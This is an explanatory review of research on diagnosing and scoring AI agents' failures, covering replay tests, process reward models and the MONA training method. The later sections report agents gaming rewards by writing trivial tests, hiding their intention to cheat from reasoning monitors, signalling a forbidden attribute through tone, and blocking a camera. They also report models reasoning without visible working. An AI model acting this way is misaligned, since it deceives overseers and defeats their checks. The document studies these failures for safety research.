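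Success can be just as unstable. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 web tasks that teams of AI agents had completed successfully and ran each one three more times. 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

They also collected 536 failed runs. Starting again from scratch, with up to three attempts, fixed 6.9% of them. Asking the team to reflect on its failed answer fixed 4.3%, and adding a critic fixed 3.7%, so neither kind of feedback beat starting again. In one rerun, the team passed by giving the expected share of snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns. The rerun hadn't fixed the original problem, because the web pages the team had read didn't contain the data.

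Luan and colleagues then replayed the recorded steps up to a suspicious one and told the team what looked wrong there. A single attempt fixed about 20% of the failures. Without advice, intervening at a random step fixed 3.7%, and intervening at the last step fixed 1.3%. The choice of step and the advice together helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Thirteen models and 62 failures

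Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the worker tended to repeat. The worker had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task. The software also went back to the worker's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, repeated it, and let the worker continue. Canale and Soulis kept the failure only if at most one of five such continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

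The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. The worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47.

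The models' settings also affected their ranking. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort because they would otherwise have used up the output limit. With a higher limit and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points, enough to move from last place to fourth. These results don't show that the models are equally good either. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two of the top models would take about 84 failures.

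Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some runs contain several separate mistakes, which a single action may not fix. Causal repair averaged 13.4 points across the models when the final check found three or more kinds of error, and 73.5 when it found only a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

### Benchmarks that score against labels

Most earlier benchmarks give a model a failed run, have it name the decisive step, and compare its answer with a label. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have saved the run. Several steps can meet this definition, but the label marks only the earliest. If a worker skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step could save the run, but a model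 that picks step 40 would get no credit.

Labels can also follow a pattern that a model can exploit without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of customer-service runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

These high scores come from the way Naagarajan and Streif labelled their data. Most of the failing agents gave up, often by handing the customer to a human, and never did anything that made the task impossible. For these runs, they labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one. They replayed 596 failures, and only 66 (11.1%) had a step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In a smaller sample of failures with such a step, the best rule based on position alone was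 right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). Guessing does this well because many runs are short.

The shortcut of always naming the last step is less accurate where people chose the labels. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which includes 58 failed runs from hand-built systems. On these runs, the shortcut is right only 12% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the best method in the original study and up to 29% for later systems. Canale and Soulis overstate the problem by citing the 67–96% range as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general.

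In ReplayRCA, the shortcut of always choosing the last step lowers the score. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step of every run but let it choose the replacement, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The score stayed well above zero because some failures need only one more action at the end. When diagnosers chose the last step themselves, the worker succeeded 90% of the time.

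Agreement with other models is also a poor guide to repair. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by causal repair, but it would have ranked first if the label for each failure had been the step that most of the other models chose.

Another way to get better labels is to create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The inserted error is known to have caused the failure, but it may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. A benchmark that accepts only the step with the inserted error would still reject a correction that works at another step.

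### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Because a company would rather prevent a bad purchase than explain it afterwards, Canale and Soulis ran a second test, in which a supervisor model follows a recorded run as if it were live. Before each irreversible action by the worker, the supervisor can allow the action or replace it with another. It can intervene only once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. The test used the 62 failures and 25 successful runs. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty to discourage needless interruptions.

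Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the five supervisors, with 29.1 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, came second with 27.5, which was not significantly lower. GPT-6.1 Sol came last with 18.1, although its score for explaining failures was close to the best. Four of the supervisors had also served as diagnosers, so Canale and Soulis could compare their supervision and diagnosis on the same 62 failures. The table does not include the cost of intervening.

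| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was statistically significant. The result shows that a good diagnoser can be a poor supervisor, but not that this is common.

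GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones, so it did not lose points by missing failures. However, it tended to intervene too early and too indirectly. In 81% of the failing runs, its replacement action made the worker look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker still had to make the important decision later and could repeat its mistake. After the run, GPT-6.1 Sol could identify where the mistake had happened and correct it there.

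Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a larger gap between predicting failure and preventing it. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful case chosen at random, the model rated the failing case as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. On questions that each required several lookups, these interventions lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points and left another's about the same.

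Their formula explains how an accurate critic can do harm. Let p be the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d.

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the failure rate p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. By the formula, intervention would raise the success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. If p were 40% and r and d stayed the same, intervention would lower the success rate by about 29 points.

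In OpsWorld, interventions did almost no damage to successful runs. The supervisors there supplied a specific action, while the critic gave only a warning or a chance to retry. That may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and agents also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show whether it does.

### What the environment must allow

Replay works only if the evaluator can restore everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a copy can easily leave something out. They saved 24 states of a software environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Each copy was identical to the original by the usual check, but 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the originals with a 5% chance of tool failure, and 20 differed with a 20% chance.

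The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 runs matched. The copies had all agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The final grades were the same in every case, so the error might not have changed a score such as causal repair. But a fixed program chose the actions in this experiment, and a language model might have reacted differently to a failed tool.

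Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random numbers before each interaction, 68 runs matched. Most of the 26 additional runs had differed only in their printed output, and when that output was ignored, only four more runs matched with the reset than without it. In another case, two restored copies passed every check but then made different database changes in response to the same request. OpsWorld avoids this problem because none of its tools behave randomly.

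Live websites are harder to restore. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. After signing with A, a company could only simulate buying from B, and the simulation would return whatever value its author had assumed for B. A refund in OpsWorld can be checked because the rules define the correct amount, but no rule defines what a contract with B would have been worth.

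### What the score leaves open

Causal repair depends on the worker that continues the run. Showing a worker the current policy helps only if the worker applies it correctly, so the same correction could succeed with one worker and fail with another. In ReplayRCA, one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures and also continued those runs. The scores could change with a different mix of workers. When developers use such continuations to label individual steps for training, the labels also depend on the worker.

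Each test also covers only one replacement at one step. The 13 diagnosers together chose 169 different points across the 62 failures, fewer than three per run, although the runs averaged 66 steps. A high score shows that a better action existed, but the original action may not have been the best even when the score is low, because the diagnoser may have missed a better one. Replay tests supplier D only if someone proposes it.

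ReplayRCA also misses acceptable choices that could have been better, such as a supplier worth 70 when another was worth 90, because it uses a pass-or-fail check and looks for repairs only in runs that failed. An evaluator could find such choices by replaying successful runs too and comparing the values of the outcomes, but only in an environment that measures those values.

The failures were also honest mistakes by small models. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks. Only three failures recurred often enough to qualify, and in all three the worker succeeded in at least 60% of continuations when the software repeated the worker's own action. It is therefore unknown whether stronger agents' mistakes are harder to repair.

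The experiments also did not include an agent that wanted a different outcome from the evaluator. If an agent favours supplier A and a diagnoser makes it open supplier B's quote, the agent may read the quote and still buy from A. Causal repair would then be about zero, even if B was the better choice. Replacing the purchase itself would bypass the agent's preference, but only if the diagnoser already knew that B was better.

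## Scoring each step of an agent's work

Replay tests one replacement at one step, usually in a failed run. A developer who wants to train an agent needs a method that takes less work per step, because it must score every step of thousands of runs, including the successful ones. Process supervision provides these scores. People or programs judge the steps in a sample of runs, and the developer usually trains a process reward model on these judgements to score other steps automatically.

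Step scores can measure different things. Suppose the purchasing agent holds valid quotes from A (worth 70) and C (worth 40). In this situation it signs with A 90% of the time and with C 10%. It never picks B, which is worth 90.

| What the score measures | Question | Score for signing with A |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the step free of mistakes, given what came before? | Correct: the quote is valid and the part fits |
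| Promise | How well will the run probably end after this step? | 70 |
| Advantage | How much better is the step than what the agent usually does here? | 70 − (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40) = 3 |

Only the advantage compares the action with alternatives, and it leaves out any that the agent never takes. Signing with A is correct, promising and better than the agent's average, but its regret is 20.

### From marked homework to automatic labels

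Process supervision of language models began with school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the model's first major mistake. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

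Models trained on final answers alone got about as many answers wrong as models trained to imitate people's worked solutions (23.5% and 22.3%). The methods differed more in how often a correct answer contained a wrong step. With reinforcement learning directly on final answers, this rate was at least 12.4%. The best method that used step labels during reinforcement learning reduced it to 3.8%. Surprisingly, using a reward model that had learned only from final answers reduced it nearly as much, to 5.5%. That model's scores agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, although Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

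Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits it with first showing that a process reward model improves mathematical reasoning by checking each step. Its dataset has about 800,000 labelled steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) removed the need for human labels by having a model finish each partial solution several times and checking the final answers. Training on the resulting scores raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones.

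In logic, a program can check exactly whether a step is correct. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) call a step valid if it follows from the steps before it. They insert an error into a valid chain of reasoning, recompute the later steps, and ask models to find the error. On 100 such chains, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first invalid step in only 82.5% of the chains. GPT-5's figures were 86.6% and 57.5%.

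The "counterfactual" in their title refers to a chain with a known mistake, not to the value of a rejected action. A purchase could pass their test at every step, from requesting quotes to signing with A, without anyone looking for B.

### Counting successful continuations

The automatic method can also estimate an advantage. Suppose a developer restores a run to the moment before a step and lets the agent continue eight times, and five of the continuations succeed. From the moment after the step, six of eight succeed. The step appears to have raised the chance of success by

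6/8 − 5/8 = 0.125.

The standard error of this difference is

√[(0.625 × 0.375)/8 + (0.75 × 0.25)/8] ≈ 0.23.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.33 to 0.58, so the step may well have done harm. The developer would need about 108 continuations from each point to reduce the standard error to half the apparent gain. A 20-step run has 21 such points, so scoring one run would take nearly 2,300 continuations.

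Developers often use a coarser rule that gives a step a 1 if any continuation from it succeeds and a 0 if none does. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule as standard in earlier work. In the example, both points would get a 1 and the apparent gain would disappear. With 16 continuations, even a step that leaves the agent a 10% chance of success gets a 1 about 81% of the time. The rule mostly detects whether success is still possible, so it can find a disastrous step but hardly distinguishes a good step from a mediocre one.

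More continuations reduce the noise but don't add alternatives. The continuations from before the step estimate

V(s) = Σₐ π(a ∣ s) Q(s, a),

in which every action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it. If the agent never signs with B, then B's 90 is multiplied by zero. If it signs with B 1% of the time, eight continuations will still miss B 92% of the time.

Training can make this worse. As the agent becomes more likely to choose A, the average that A is compared with approaches 70, so A's advantage approaches zero. If the agent always signs with A, the advantage is exactly zero, whether A is the best supplier or the worst.

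Letting a different agent continue the work can bring in other alternatives. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that step rewards should be advantages instead of values, and that developers should measure them under a separate "prover" policy. A prover that signed with A and B equally often would average 80, and A's advantage would fall from 3 to −10. The paper proposes provers to improve training, not to uncover missing options. Developers have to choose the prover carefully, because a very strong one succeeds from almost any position and so can give credit to steps that contribute nothing. The prover also has to try B before B can affect the score.

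### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues argue that correctness is a poor standard for judging an agent's steps. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often press "back", so the mistake does little harm. A useful step can also seem to lead away from the goal, as when an agent must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there.

Their process reward model, AgentPRM, predicts each step's promise, which they define as the expected final reward if the agent carries on from there. They also train it to predict progress, the change in promise since the previous step:

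progress = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Progress equals the advantage when the reward comes only at the end and the environment always responds to an action in the same way. The value of the present situation, V(sₜ), then equals the value of the action that led to it, so subtracting either gives the same result.

If the environment involves chance, progress also includes luck. Suppose the agent asks for a quote, which gives its position an expected value of 50. The price happens to be low, raising the value to 60. If the agent's next action is exactly average, that action has a value of 60 and an advantage of zero, but its progress is 10, so an evaluator that scores progress would credit the agent for the low price.

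Xi and colleagues get training labels by sampling 16 complete runs per task instead of restarting the agent at every step. They estimate each step's value from the final result and the model's predictions for the later steps, a technique called temporal difference learning. If the model gives a step a low score but the run goes on to do well, the step's label rises.

They tested the scores by using them to guide a search. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the most promising branches. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent when the search kept eight branches and tried eight actions from each. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and TextCraft is a crafting game. The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and the BabyAI figures are average rewards out of 100.

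| Benchmark | Best fine-tuned agent without search | Search with final-outcome model | Search with promise only | Search with AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

The gain on WebShop is large, but on BabyAI the promise-only model did almost as well. Each benchmark had only 90 to 100 tasks, which makes the 12-point lead on TextCraft less certain. When Xi and colleagues removed the progress term from training, performance on the agent tasks dropped. Generating labels from repeated continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and led to a lower success rate, 70.5%.

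A search of this kind assigns values to actions that the agent then rejects, but those values are predictions learned from the agent's past runs. For a supplier the agent has never used, AgentPRM has the same weakness as an outcome model fitted to a log without overlap. It also scores only the actions that the agent proposes.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares actions across runs without a learned scorer. It addresses early training, when a small model failed in 96.5% of its runs and most groups of runs at the same task contained no success, so final outcomes gave a developer almost nothing to compare. But 72.2% of the actions in failed runs still produced a useful signal, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

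One method has a language model write a list of conditions for each type of task before training starts. A step earns points for finding relevant evidence or completing a required operation, and extra points the first time a condition is met. It loses points for an invalid action. The method then groups steps that different runs took in similar situations and compares their points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's WebShop score was 6.0% to 12.6% higher than those of competing methods.

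If seven of eight runs sign with A and the other signs with C, such a method can compare A with C, but not either of them with B. An agent that looks for more suppliers also earns nothing for it unless the author of the list of conditions thought to include that.

Agents can exploit a learned step scorer, as they can any other reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the resulting rise in scores may not reflect better reasoning.

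### Reading the advantage off a trained model

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets step scores without training a scorer. It compares two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning (the reference, π_ref) and one from after it (π*). The idea is that training makes valuable actions more likely, so the change in an action's probability should reveal its value.

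The derivation starts from a common training objective, which rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from the reference. The strength of the penalty is β. In each situation, the best policy maximises

Σₐ π(a ∣ s) · [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a ∣ s) / π_ref(a ∣ s))],

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π*(a ∣ s) = π_ref(a ∣ s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

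β log(π*(a ∣ s) / π_ref(a ∣ s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s).

Substituting this into the objective shows that β log Z(s) is the best value attainable in the situation after subtracting the penalty. Oh and colleagues write this value as V*(s), so the left-hand side is an advantage, which they call the progress advantage. The result also holds when tools or users respond unpredictably, because Q averages over their responses.

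Suppose the reference model picks each of the three suppliers a third of the time and β is 20. Then V* is about 75.5, and training leads to these probabilities:

| Supplier | Value | Probability before training | Probability after training | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 33% | 25% | −5.5 |
| B | 90 | 33% | 69% | +14.5 |
| C | 40 | 33% | 6% | −35.5 |

If the trained agent signs with A, an evaluator with access to both versions can see that B was better by 20, even though nobody bought from B in that run. No other step score described here compares the agent's choice with a rejected alternative so directly.

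The baseline is slightly lower than the one in an ordinary advantage. The trained agent's purchases are worth 82.1 on average, and subtracting the penalty of 6.6 gives a baseline of 75.5. The agent's own choices therefore score +6.6 on average instead of zero, so a small positive score doesn't mean that a choice was better than average.

A more serious limitation is that Q is the value according to the reward used in training. Suppose the agent's maker had added a commission of 30 to the reward for signing with A. A's score would then be +11.9 and B's +1.9, and the evaluator would conclude that A was the better choice. If the agent never tried B in training, B's score would reflect only what the model had generalised from other purchases. Oh and colleagues test the method on actions that agents took, not on ones they rejected, so using it to value B is an inference from the formula.

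In their main test, they generated eight runs per task and picked the one with the highest score. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks: tool calls over several turns (BFCL), shopping (WebShop), office-style tasks with tools (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench). In the "single run", the model always took its most probable next token.

| Benchmark | Average of the eight runs | Best other scorer | Progress advantage | Single run | At least one of eight succeeds |
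|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop | 26.4% | 33.0% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo | 89.0% | 88.7% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench airline | 64.8% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 60.0% | 78.0% |

The progress advantage was the best scorer or tied for best on all four benchmarks, but most of its lead came from WebShop. On AgentDojo, generating a single run without scoring would have worked better. With a smaller model, Gemma4-4B, the progress advantage raised average success across the benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8%, while the best other scorer reached 33.6%.

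These figures are also somewhat optimistic. The formula scores single tokens, and Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining those scores into a score for a run and reported the best one for each setting. When they used one fixed combination in every setting, the method still had the best average rank of the eight methods at picking runs, but they had chosen that combination on the same tests.

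Oh and colleagues also used the score to predict which runs had succeeded. They measured the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On airline tasks, this was 0.72 to 0.87 for the progress advantage across four agents, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On retail tasks the judge was mostly better, at 0.66 to 0.90 compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the progress advantage. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and for one agent the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96. They don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

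The formula assumes that the trained model is the best policy for its objective and that the evaluator has the exact reference. Outsiders can't easily check either assumption, since companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models. Oh and colleagues measured how much the wrong reference hurts results by training a small model on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, scoring with the right reference selected a successful run out of 128 for every starting position. Scoring with an earlier version of the model instead beat random selection by only 4.1 points.

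In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended 80% of the time, all the references tested helped about equally, and all fell well short of always picking a successful run when one existed. Some of this shortfall is expected from any score that measures decisions, because such a score can't identify runs that succeeded by luck.

Many training methods have no explicit penalty and instead limit how far each update can change the model's probabilities. Oh and colleagues prove that if every probability stays within a small factor of the reference policy's, the two policies stay close overall. This result makes the formula more plausible for such methods, but closeness alone doesn't make the log ratio equal to an advantage.

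### What people can label

People can also judge an agent's steps directly. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, which five models had produced on 200 tasks. The tasks involved answering questions, searching the web, calling tools and serving customers. Each step got one of three labels:

- **+1** if it was correct and clearly advanced the task
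- **0** if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as opening a valid link that turned out to be dead
- **−1** if it was wrong or harmful

After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. This rule makes the labels more consistent but moves them further from an advantage. Suppose an agent misreads the budget and then picks the best supplier within the wrong budget. The second step gets −1, although it may be the best action for an agent in that position.

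Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models, which might have influenced them, so Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 runs without the models' labels. The new labels matched the original ones for 84.1% of the steps.

The share of correct steps is a poor guide to how well a run went. In failed runs of the tool-calling tasks, 64.3% of the steps were correct, while 14.0% of the steps in successful question-answering runs were incorrect. The weakest agent had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. A company that paid for a high share of correct steps could end up with an agent that stops early.

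Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human label for 81.6% of the steps and found the first mistake, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of the runs. The best open-weight model, Kimi-K2.5 with reasoning switched on, scored 75.9% and 62.4%. The two models they examined most closely gave too many +1 labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

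One reason they give for this trouble is that how useful a neutral step is may depend on whether other actions would have been enough. For example, a search that turns up nothing new is wasteful if the agent already had what it needed, but sensible if it had no better lead. Annotators who label the step taken must use their own judgement to make this comparison.

The labels can still help to choose between runs. On GAIA, a set of research questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning picked a successful run out of eight for 56.6% of the tasks when it judged only the outcomes, and for 64.2% when it also used the share of steps it considered correct. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 53 tasks, so the gain would be four tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview without reasoning, the gain was one task.

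Even a perfect annotator would not solve the purchasing problem. Signing with A is factually sound and completes the task, so it gets a +1. The definition of a correct step doesn't require the annotator to consider what signing with B would have brought.

### Written reasoning as a record of alternatives

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may contain the comparison that the scores lack. Suppose the agent writes that it found B, expected a contract with B to be worth 90, and rejected it because delivery would take two weeks. The evaluator can then check the delivery time and ask B for a quote.

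Scoring each step works only if the agent writes down the alternatives it considered and its real reasons for choosing. Uesato and colleagues found that a correct answer can follow incorrect written steps. Training can make what a model writes differ even more from what it does.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against training a model hard to make its written reasoning look good.

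The experiment was about cheating, but the same incentive could arise when an agent rejects alternatives in a purchase. If a company marks an agent down whenever its reasoning mentions a better supplier that it didn't choose, the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing that supplier or by not mentioning it. Rewarding long lists of alternatives could instead lead the agent to overjustify its choices with needless comparisons.

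An agent may also make the comparison without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found in December 2026 that models can now solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without written working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

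These times estimate the difficulty of mathematics tasks and don't apply directly to purchasing decisions. Still, comparing three quotes is a short task by this standard, so an evaluator can't assume that a capable agent needs to write the comparison down.

The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The findings include no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

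An evaluator can therefore learn more from what the agent's written reasoning includes than from what it leaves out. If the reasoning mentions B, the evaluator can investigate B, even if the agent's estimate of its value is wrong. If the reasoning never mentions B, the agent may have missed it, considered it without saying so, or deliberately left it out. The record of the agent's actions can narrow this down by showing whether the agent opened B's quote. If it didn't, the evaluator has to look for other suppliers independently.

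## Training experiments with feedback before or after the outcome

An evaluator can score an agent's step before or after its outcome. Scoring before relies on a prediction, which may be wrong or may come from the agent itself, while scoring after relies on a result that the agent may have arranged to look good. Two training methods from 2025 take opposite approaches. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) rewards each action by what an overseer expects it to lead to, and keeps later results out of that reward. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the evaluator scores only after seeing a simulated outcome.

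### Approval in place of later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focus on hacks that require at least two steps. Each step can look harmless, so an overseer may never notice the plan.

Suppose a purchasing agent first writes the checklist for inspecting deliveries and then picks a supplier. An overseer gives a strict checklist 10 points and a lenient one 8. Deliveries then score 70 on average under the strict checklist and 90 under the lenient one, because the lenient one overlooks faults. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise its expected return, which adds the two scores together when γ = 1. The strict checklist then brings 80 and the lenient one 98, so the agent learns to write lenient checklists. MONA trains it to maximise only

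r_now(sₜ, aₜ) + r_approval(sₜ, aₜ),

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The checklist now earns 10 or 8, and the inspection score counts only towards the choice of supplier. The agent has no reason to write a lenient checklist.

Process supervision, in which a developer scores every step, doesn't achieve this on its own, because ordinary training still adds the scores for later steps to the reward for earlier ones.

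Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA limits the incentive to the current step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that step. It could also still carry out a multi-step hack, since it may find one by chance or have learned the habit elsewhere.

### Three environments with a built-in shortcut

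Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that involved language models, both methods used the same scores, so they differed only in whether later scores counted toward the training signal for earlier steps.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. When the problem was to sort a list, the ordinarily trained agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its code then returned the list unchanged. This agent earned a higher measured score than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

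The set-up probably made the model more likely than usual to take the shortcut. A penalty for long code favoured trivial answers, and the prompt described the model as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The correct answer, by construction, matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

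0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent came close to this limit, while the ordinarily trained agent exceeded it. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing in either agent's summaries, but the ordinarily trained agent had conveyed nationality through tone. It praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

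The researchers doubt that the monitor caused the hidden signalling. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid the nationality in the tone. The model probably avoided the subject before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score with both boxes if it blocks the camera's view with one of them. The agent learned this trick under ordinary training and the intended behaviour under MONA. MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering a hack, because it also removed the trick from an agent that had started out using it every time.

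These results show that the method can remove an incentive to hack, but the designers built each environment around a known shortcut, so the results don't show how common such incentives are. Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents settled into competitive bidding under both methods.

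MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

### When the overseer misjudges a good plan

Suppose the overseer expects a contract with supplier A to be worth 70 and one with the unfamiliar supplier B to be worth 55, but the contract with B would actually bring 90. A MONA agent learns to sign with A, which costs the company 20 each time. Even if the agent tries B during training and the contract brings 90, the reward for choosing B stays the same, whereas ordinary training would use that result to set the reward.

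Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. That move would have been hard to produce with MONA, because a human overseer would not have approved of it. In Go, the final result is a reliable measure of success, so refusing to learn from it has no benefit. When the reward may be faulty, however, a baffling plan that scores well could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

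How well a MONA agent performs depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval for each action equals the value an optimal policy would get after that action, MONA produces an optimal policy. If it equals the value an expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it takes the action with the highest approval at every step, and the expert may not.

Approval doesn't have to be precise. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval and compensated by training the agent to look a few steps ahead. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon (the number of steps ahead) gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons generally made the agent more capable but also more likely to hack.

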